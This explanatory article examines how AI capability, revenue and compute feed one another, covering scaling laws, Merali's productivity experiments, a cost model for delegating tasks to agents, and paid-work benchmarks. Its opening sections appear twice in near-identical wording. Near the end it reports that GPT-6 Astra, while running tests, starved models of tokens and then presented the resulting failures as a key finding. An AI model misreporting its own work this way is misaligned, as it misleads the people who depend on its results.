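# Why more capable AI earns more, and how its earnings pay for more computing power

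## How capability, revenue and computing power are connected

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build and sell artificial intelligence in two stages, both of which use enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. First they train a model, using specialised chips in a data centre to adjust billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until the model predicts text well and follows instructions. Then they run the finished model for customers, who pay by subscription or by usage. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. More capable models have attracted more paying users, and the revenue, along with money from investors who expect more revenue, has gone into more chips and data centres. This cycle, in which revenue from better AI pays for the compute to improve it further, is the compute feedback loop.

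OpenAI presents the loop as its business plan. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), describes a "flywheel" in which compute yields stronger models, stronger models bring wider adoption, adoption brings revenue, and revenue "funds the next wave of compute and innovation". OpenAI uses this account to raise money, so it is not neutral. The account also combines four separate claims, any of which could be false even if the others were true.

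### The four links

The link from computing power to capability holds if a developer who spends more on training gets a model that can do noticeably more. Besides chips, the developer needs enough good data and a sense of how to divide the budget between a bigger model and a longer training run. Researchers know more about this link than about the other three because they can train models of many sizes and compare them.

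The link from capability to revenue is harder to isolate. A better model earns more only if customers notice the improvement in work they would pay for, and if no rival sells something nearly as good for much less. One such rival is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Revenue can also rise without a better model, either through diffusion, the spread of an existing technology to more users and uses, or because the seller has found more chips. Friar reports that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute", and that both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Better models would produce that pattern, but so would adding capacity to serve customers who were already waiting. Anthropic describes such a shortage in the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, writing that "customer demand exceeds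 available compute", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

A company can invest what it has earned or what investors and lenders provide in the expectation of later earnings. At Anthropic, the outside funding is much larger. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a Substack post by thezvi, quotes the prospectus's figure of $141.1 billion raised by the end of June 2026. The company's revenue in the first half of that year was about $16 billion. Investment therefore depends more on confidence in future earnings than on current revenue, so it can exceed revenue for years or stop while revenue is still growing.

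Turning investment into computing power takes chips, electricity, buildings and time. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic bought much of its present capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. Developers therefore order compute based on forecasts, often through compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease computing power over several years. In many cases, the buyer must pay whether or not it uses the computing power. Only part of the spending on AI chips provides compute for the companies best known for their models. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had about 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

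### What more compute does to a model

Two studies, from 2020 and 2022, are the classic evidence that more compute makes models more capable. Both measure a model by its loss. A language model processes text as tokens, units somewhat shorter than a word, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The lower the probability it gave to the token that did come next, the larger the penalty. The loss is the average of these penalties, so a lower loss means better prediction.

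Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When they increased model size, data and compute together, the loss fell along a smooth curve:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. The small exponent matters economically because it means that the returns to compute, though dependable, diminish steeply. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. To halve the loss on this curve, a developer would need 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute.

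The curve could not continue forever, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated where it would have to fail. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach zero loss. Their equations also contradicted one another at about 9 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, give or take a factor of ten, because they had concluded that a developer should add data only slowly as compute grows. The largest training run known in January 2025 was well past that point, at about 5 × 10^25 operations according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). The 2020 equation is now outdated and is not a reliable guide to today's models.

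Two years later, a DeepMind team corrected the advice about data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's group had recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and estimated the best balance between model size and data in three ways. All three methods showed that the two should grow in nearly equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. The team traced part of the earlier error to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments a model makes at each training step, which trainers normally reduce as a run nears its end. Kaplan's group had used the same learning rate schedule for runs of every length. Loss measured midway through a long schedule is higher than the loss of a short run that has completed its own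 schedule, and this distorted their estimate of the value of extra data.

DeepMind then tested the correction with a model called Chinchilla, which used the same amount of training compute as the company's earlier model, Gopher, but allocated it differently.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Perplexity on Wikitext103 (lower is better) | 7.75 | 7.16 |
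| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the improvement in the table corresponds to a fall in loss of only about 4%. The same change of recipe raised the MMLU score by 7.6 percentage points, to a level above what professional forecasters had expected of the best model in the world a year later. Hoffmann and colleagues warn, however, that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which may have included some of the test passages and would then make its perplexity look better than it should. They also had only two comparable runs at this scale. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics, so a lower loss does not guarantee improvement at any particular task.

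Still, it is not mysterious that a small fall in loss can go with a large gain in ability. Hoffmann's group wrote the loss as a sum of three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E stands for the unpredictability of language itself, which no amount of training removes. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Suppose E is 1.7, Kaplan's very rough guess, and a model has reached a loss of 2.0. A 4% improvement then lowers the loss by 0.08, more than a quarter of the 0.3 that could still be removed. Kaplan and colleagues also wrote that smooth quantitative change "can mask major qualitative improvements". Early language models failed at three-digit addition and larger ones did it easily. Our World in Data gives this as an example of an abrupt jump, but notes that some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests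 are scored.

The form of the law has held up better than its numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still gives a power law with a floor as the basic model, but treats it as a local fit because different experiments yield different slopes. Forecasting ability, let alone sales, from a compute budget requires assumptions that the curve does not contain.

Chinchilla also shows that more compute is only one way to improve a model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's was equivalent to using 1.75 times the compute for a model the size of GPT-2, and 4 times for one the size of Google's PaLM. Improvements in methods that let developers reach the same capability with less training compute are called algorithmic progress. Hoffmann's recipe was published in a paper, so every competitor could use it for free.

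Hoffmann's optimum is about 20 training tokens per parameter, but many developers now train small models on far more text than that, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. They deliberately use training compute less efficiently because small models are cheap to run for customers.

### Where the compute goes now

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text. A second phase, reinforcement learning, has since also come to use a lot of compute. In this phase the model attempts problems, often in mathematics or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* describes it as the step that produces "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o3.

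For a time, most of the progress seems to have come from this phase. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that OpenAI scaled up its pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, then another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which it quietly retired. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis, claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later training alone. It adds that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining. Both accounts come from outsiders, and public data on how reinforcement learning scales are thin, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* acknowledges. The open literature cited here has no curve for reinforcement learning as well tested as Hoffmann's.

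## How capability, revenue and computing power are connected

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build and sell artificial intelligence in two stages, both of which use enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. First they train a model, using specialised chips in a data centre to adjust billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until the model predicts text well and follows instructions. Then they run the finished model for customers, who pay by subscription or by usage. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and more capable models have attracted more paying users. The revenue from those users, together with money from investors who expect more revenue, has gone into more chips and data centres, which are used to make better models. This cycle is the compute feedback loop.

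OpenAI describes the loop as its business plan. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), described a "flywheel" in which compute yields stronger models, stronger models bring wider adoption, adoption brings revenue, and revenue "funds the next wave of compute and innovation". OpenAI uses this account to raise money, so it is hardly neutral. The account also combines four separate claims, any of which could be false even if the others were true.

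### The four links

The link from computing power to capability holds if a developer who spends more on training gets a noticeably more capable model. Besides chips, this requires enough good data and a sense of how to divide the budget between a bigger model and a longer training run. Researchers can test this link experimentally by training models of many sizes and comparing them.

The link from capability to revenue is harder to isolate. A better model earns more only if customers notice the improvement in work they would pay for, and if no rival sells something nearly as good for much less. Such a rival can be an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Revenue can also rise without a better model, either through diffusion, the spread of an existing technology to more users and uses, or because the seller has found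 more chips. Friar reports that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute", with both roughly tripling each year from 2023 to 2025. Better models could explain that pattern, but so could unmet demand that OpenAI was able to serve only as it added computing power. Anthropic reported such unmet demand in the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, writing that "customer demand exceeds available compute", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

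A company can spend what it has earned, or what investors and lenders provide in the hope of later earnings. At Anthropic, the second amount is much larger. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a Substack post by thezvi, quotes the prospectus's figure of $141.1 billion raised by the end of June 2026; the company's revenue in the first half of that year was about $16 billion. Investment therefore depends more on confidence in future revenue than on current revenue. It can exceed revenue for years, and it can also stop while revenue is still growing.

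Turning investment into computing power takes chips, electricity, buildings and time. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its recent rise in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Developers therefore order compute based on forecasts, often through compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease computing power over several years. Many of these contracts require payment even if the buyer doesn't use the computing power. Not all spending on AI chips provides compute for the companies best known for their models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had about 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

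### What more compute does to a model

The classic evidence that more computing power makes models more capable comes from two studies, published in 2020 and 2022. Both measure a model by its loss. A language model reads text as tokens, units somewhat shorter than a word, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is an average penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

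Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When they increased model size, data and compute together, the loss fell along a smooth curve:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. The small exponent matters economically because it means that the returns to compute, though dependable, diminish steeply. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss on this curve would take 2^20 times the compute, roughly a million times as much.

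The curve could not continue forever, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reach zero loss. Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where it would have to fail. Their equations contradicted one another at about 9 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, give or take a factor of ten, because the paper had concluded that a developer should add data only slowly as compute grows. The largest training run on record in January 2025 was well past that point, at about 5 × 10^25 operations according to figures in Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), so the 2020 equation is not a reliable guide to today's models.

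Two years later, a team at DeepMind corrected the advice about data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's group would have made the model 5.5 times as large and trained it on only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and estimated the best division in three ways. All three methods showed that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. They traced part of the earlier error to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments a model makes at each step, which trainers normally reduce as a run nears its end. Kaplan's group had used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. A loss measured halfway through a long schedule looks worse than the loss of a short run that has completed its own schedule, and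 this distorted their estimate of the value of extra data.

DeepMind then tested the correction with a model called Chinchilla, which used the same training compute as its earlier model Gopher but allocated it differently.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Perplexity on Wikitext103 (lower is better) | 7.75 | 7.16 |
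| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the improvement in the table corresponds to a fall in loss of only about 4%. The same change in training recipe raised the MMLU score by 7.6 percentage points, to a level above what a panel of forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher and may have seen some of the test passages, which would make its perplexity look better than it should. They also had only two comparable runs at this scale. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics, so a lower loss does not guarantee better performance on a particular task.

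Still, it is not mysterious that a small fall in loss can go with a large gain in ability. Hoffmann's group wrote the loss as a sum of three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E stands for the unpredictability of language, which no amount of training removes. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Suppose that E is 1.7, Kaplan's very rough guess, and that a model has reached a loss of 2.0. A 4% improvement then lowers the loss by 0.08, more than a quarter of the 0.3 that training could still remove. Kaplan and colleagues also wrote that smooth quantitative change "can mask major qualitative improvements". Our World in Data gives three-digit addition as an example of an abrupt jump, since early language models struggled with it and larger ones did it easily. It also notes that some researchers attribute such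 jumps to the way testers score the answers.

The form of the scaling law has held up better than its numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still gives a power law with a floor as the basic model, but treats it as a local fit because different experiments yield different slopes. Using a compute budget to forecast a model's ability, let alone its sales, therefore requires assumptions that the curve does not contain.

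Chinchilla also shows that developers can improve a model without using more compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the switch from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's was worth as much as 1.75 times the compute for a model of GPT-2's size, and 4 times for one as large as Google's PaLM. Improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute is called algorithmic progress. Hoffmann's recipe was published in a paper, so every competitor could use it for free.

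For commercial reasons, some developers have since moved away from Hoffmann's optimum of about 20 training tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they train small models on far more text. They accept less efficient training because a small model is cheap to run for customers.

### Where the compute goes now

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text. Reinforcement learning, a later phase, has since come to use a lot of compute as well. The model attempts problems, often in mathematics or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* describes this phase as the step that produces "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o3.

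For a time, most of OpenAI's progress seems to have come from reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* recounts that the company scaled up pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, then another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which it quietly retired. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later training alone. It adds that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining. Both accounts come from outside OpenAI, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says the data on scaling reinforcement learning is limited. How compute translates into capability now depends partly on reinforcement learning, which Hoffmann's curve does not describe.

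Inference compute is the computing power used to run a finished model for its users. Reasoning models use more of it because they work through a problem at length before they answer. This raises the developer's costs each time the model is used, whereas the developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over every customer. However, Epoch AI points out that the price of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, so the added expense may not last.

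The companies' division of compute between these purposes is partly known. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference; a year earlier, research and training had taken the larger share. Tom's Hardware calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic devoted at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 to serving customers, and at least 66% to training, research and internal use.

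Most research compute spending goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. These figures combine pretraining and reinforcement learning. They show that revenue returned to research mostly pays for trials, and a competitor that learns the results might avoid much of that expense. Denain and Wu have data from only three companies and leave open how often that happens.

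### The measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, this is 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Training compute doesn't measure how well the developer used those operations, so two models with equal training compute can differ considerably in capability, as Gopher and Chinchilla did.

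The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability by combining results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A single score hides differences between fields. Astra led in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures a model's time horizon. METR measures how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A time horizon of two hours therefore means two hours of human work, however fast the model runs.

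Revenue is what a company books over a stated period. A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year, and the two differ widely in a fast-growing company. thezvi gives Anthropic's revenue as $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a preliminary figure, and about $35 billion for the twelve months to the end of September. Four times the quarterly figure is $67 billion, nearly double its revenue over the twelve months. OpenAI's published figures are also run rates. Even booked revenues aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic has counted all its sales through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI counted only 20% of such sales before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

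Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on lasting assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Accountants spread the cost over the years the asset is in use. Operating costs, such as wages, electricity and rented computing power, count against profit as the company incurs them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. The same computing power can therefore appear as an operating cost at Anthropic and as capex at Amazon, so adding the two figures counts it twice.

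### The present pace

Training compute for frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year. Multiplying these two rates gives roughly fivefold growth. By that calculation, about three-quarters of the growth, measured in doublings, comes from higher spending and a quarter from better chip performance per dollar, so the first link depends heavily on the supply of money.

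The ECI of the best model has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training have improved by 6 points a year. By this measure, a change in how developers used their compute mattered at least as much as the steady growth in the amount.

The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of the computing power used to train frontier models. That growth has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023. The largest training runs can outgrow the supply of chips for a while by lasting longer or using a bigger share of the chips, but neither can continue indefinitely. Epoch AI nonetheless judges that its trends "appear set to continue through 2030".

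Whether they do depends on how strong each link is. Economists would express this strength as an elasticity. The elasticity of revenue to compute, for instance, is the percentage by which revenue rises when training compute rises by one per cent. If the links are weak, the loop needs outside money to continue. It also matters whether oversight can keep pace, including the laws, public bodies, outside evaluators and company rules that check how developers build and release AI. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training run becomes 25 times larger in two years, which is a short time for a legislature to draft a law, pass it and bring it into force.

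## Experiments on what a more capable model is worth

A developer makes money from lowering a model's loss only if customers get more or better work done as a result. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, ran two experiments to find out whether they do. Merali gave professionals models trained with different amounts of compute, based part of their pay on their results, and compared the speed and quality of their work.

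### Merali's experiments

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators through the websites Freelancer and Fiverr to translate six short texts each from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translator did one text unaided, as a measure of skill. For the other five, Merali randomly assigned each translator to one of 13 language models or to a control group without AI. Three experienced translators graded each translation out of seven. Participants earned $10 for the whole set, plus $2 for each translation that scored at least six, so their earnings per minute reflect quality as well as speed.

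For each tenfold increase in a model's training compute, translators took 12.3% less time per text, received grades 0.25 points higher and earned 16.1% more per minute. One per cent more compute therefore made a translator about 0.065% more productive. Slower translators benefited more, taking 21.1% less time, compared with 4.9% less for faster ones. The 13 models spanned little more than a hundredfold range of compute, so the study provides no direct evidence about much larger ones.

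If every customer's productivity responded in the same way, earnings per minute would rise by about 11% a year with training compute growing fivefold a year, while the cost of training would grow 3.5-fold a year. A developer could still profit by selling the same model to millions of people, but helping the same people do the same tasks slightly faster would not support that growth in spending for long. The developer would also need more customers, or models that can do work that earlier ones could not do at all.

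Merali's second paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) studied consultants, data analysts and managers. Over 500 took part, most of them from the research platform Prolific, after a screening survey eliminated about 90% of applicants. The tasks included evaluating vendors' contracts, analysing the results of an A/B test and correcting a junior colleague's report on whether to build a textile factory in Greece. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an expert graded it at least five out of seven. Merali again randomly assigned each participant one of 13 models or none.

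| | Translators (2024) | Consultants, analysts and managers (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a task | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time with any AI, compared with none | −31% | −6%, not significant |
| Time, per tenfold training compute | −12.3% | −6%, not significant |
| Grade out of 7, per tenfold training compute | +0.25 | no change |
| Earnings per minute, per tenfold training compute | +$0.19 | +$0.22, not significant |

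The second paper's main result is that each year of model progress, measured by release date, cut the time a task took by 8%. This trend is statistically significant, but Merali placed the workers without AI at November 2022, the start of the time scale. The 8% therefore partly reflects the difference between having a model and having none, not just between newer and older models. The estimate for compute uses only people who had AI, and it is very uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 16% less time to 6% more for each tenfold increase in compute.

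Merali combines these two estimates to divide the gains between compute and algorithmic progress. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, which by the second estimate would cut task time by 4.8% a year. Subtracting this from the total of 8.3% leaves 3.5% for algorithmic progress and anything else that changed, including users' growing experience. These figures give shares of 58% and 42%, though the abstract reports 56% and 44%. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the 4.8%. The subtraction also mixes two samples, since only the total includes people without AI. The study is therefore weak evidence that compute contributed more than algorithmic progress.

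The paper's claim that access to AI raised basic earnings per minute by 81% also needs qualifying. That figure is a gain of 56 cents divided by 69 cents, the baseline in a regression that adjusts for profession and task. The control group's simple average was 98 cents, and the unadjusted gain was 49 cents, or 50%. Average time per task fell by only about 6%. These results are compatible because a few people who finish very quickly can raise average earnings per minute a lot while barely changing average time. The typical participant therefore probably gained less than 81%.

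Surprisingly, people produced no better analytical work with the stronger models than with the weaker ones. Their work was graded about 4.35 on average whichever model they had, compared with 3.5 for people working alone. Merali also had experts grade what the models produced with no human involved. Those grades rose by half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above six. People improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. If customers generally behave like this, a developer can improve its model a great deal without improving the work its customers hand in. However, the translators' grades did rise with compute, and the analytical result rests on 167 pieces of work, so it may not hold elsewhere.

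Neither experiment covers projects that last days, or the time organisations spend coordinating people. In the second, participants could only exchange text with a chatbot and had limited access to tools. Newer models brought no clear improvement on tasks that required many steps in other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Models that can operate the software themselves might do better. The experiments also leave out the price of the models. Merali provided them free, so the results show how assistance affected workers' output but not how much an employer would pay for that assistance.

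Merali nonetheless extrapolates from both experiments to the American economy, using a formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu. It multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI, 19.9%, by the average saving on those tasks and by labour's share of costs, 57%. The result is 6.9% higher productivity after ten years in the first paper and about 20% in the second. The second figure looks too high even on the paper's own assumptions, because the formula uses the saving in cost and Merali enters a 175% rise in productivity. Someone who becomes 2.75 times as productive costs 64% less per task, and entering 64% gives about 7%. Merali also assumes in both papers that using AI will pay for every exposed task, whereas Acemoglu assumed it would pay for 23% of them. Whether it pays depends on how often the model succeeds and how much it costs to check whether it has.

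### When a task is worth handing over

Merali's participants used a model as an aid. Developers now also sell agents, programs in which a model carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A customer who delegates a task to an agent must run the agent, check the result and, if it is unacceptable, have a person do the task.

Let H be the cost of having a person do the task, A the cost of running the model, V the cost of checking its work and p the probability of success. Delegation costs A + V + (1 − p)H on average, against H for doing the task by hand. The expected saving is the difference:

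S = pH − V − A

Take a task with H = $400, V = $100 and A = $20. The customer breaks even when the success rate p is (V + A)/H, or 0.30. Below that rate delegation loses money, so an improvement from 0.10 to 0.25 would be worth nothing to this customer, even if it looked impressive on a benchmark. The expected saving is $80 at p = 0.5 and $200 at p = 0.8, so a 60% rise in the success rate increases the saving by 150%. The saving grows faster because the customer pays the same $120 for running and checking whether or not the model succeeds, and each further success therefore adds $400 to the saving.

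The most a customer would pay for the model is pH − V, which rises from $100 to $220 between those two success rates. Competition may keep the price far lower, in which case customers keep most of the gain.

The acceleration fades as the model becomes reliable. Even at p = 1 the saving is only $280, because the customer still spends $100 on checking. The saving can rise further only if the model becomes cheaper to run or the customer trusts it enough to check less. If a check catches every failure and an undetected failure costs L, skipping the check saves money on average when L is less than H + V/(1 − p). With the same costs as before, that limit is $900 at p = 0.8 and $10,400 at p = 0.99. A model that improves from 0.8 to 0.99 can therefore work unchecked on tasks where mistakes cost more than ten times as much.

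Longer tasks have a larger H because they take a person more hours. The effect on V varies. The table compares the $400 task with one that costs ten times as much, whether a person or a model does it, under two assumptions about checking.

| Success rate | H = $400, V = $100, A = $20 | H = $4,000, V = $1,000, A = $200 | H = $4,000, V = $300, A = $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −$40 | −$400 | $300 |
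| 0.3 | $0 | $0 | $700 |
| 0.5 | $80 | $800 | $1,500 |
| 0.8 | $200 | $2,000 | $2,700 |

If checking also costs ten times as much, the break-even rate stays at 0.30 and every saving or loss is ten times as large. If checking costs only three times as much, as it might for software with good automatic tests, the break-even rate falls to 0.125. Checking can also cost more than ten times as much, as with a long financial or legal report where the checker may have to trace each claim back to its source. At V = $3,000, the break-even rate would be 0.80.

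Models also succeed less often at longer tasks. METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate, p, is 0.5. If all three costs grow in proportion to task length, a model with twice the time horizon saves twice as much on a task at its horizon. A longer time horizon can therefore make a model more valuable even though p stays at 0.5 in the calculation.

### Tests on paid work

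To estimate p for real jobs, researchers have built tests from paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work on the same project. The agent succeeds if a client would accept its work as at least as good. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

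Scores had risen considerably by summer 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Scores rose partly because the models were better and partly because the testers had improved the scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the agents had over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours of computing time per project. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first then revised it.

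The Decoder puts the combined value of the 240 projects at $144,000, an average of $600 each. By the formula, a client who sent every project to an agent would break even if running the agent and checking its work cost $15 a project at the original success rate, or $95 at Fable 5's. It would be hard to run an agent for hours and have someone competent inspect an architectural model or an animation for $95, so delegating every project would probably still lose money. A client who knew which projects suited an agent could already save money by delegating only those.

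OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more conventional office work. Its tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations, across the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. The researchers found that the quality of the best models' work was improving roughly linearly over time and approaching that of experts.

More recent scores are harder to interpret. OpenAI has built a successor, GDPval v2, from longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra and generated 22% fewer output tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI designed both the model and the test, and we cannot tell from a difference in points whether the newer model has crossed anyone's break-even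 rate. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, runs its own version, on which Fable 5 led in June with a score of 1932. That score is not a percentage, so it cannot be used as p either.

The tasks in these tests are also tidier than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, APEX-Agents, for Epoch AI. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful. But the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a very high score would not show that a model could do a whole job, which also involves deciding what needs doing, gathering the background and fitting the result into the rest of the work.

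In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards that Epoch AI applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in the October round, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output. The errors could be hard to spot. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

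Unfinished work like this can still be useful, which the simple formula leaves out. If a person can repair the draft for a cost R instead of starting again, the saving is H − R − V − A. In the $400 example, a flawed draft saves money as long as repairs cost less than $280. But a reviewer who trusted GPT-6 Astra's supposed finding might have done more harm than if there had been no draft.

Fable 5.1 did succeed at one task in Hong and colleagues' test. It could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested those two models and four others on the remaining tasks in November. None met the organisation's standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra then had the two highest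 scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability.

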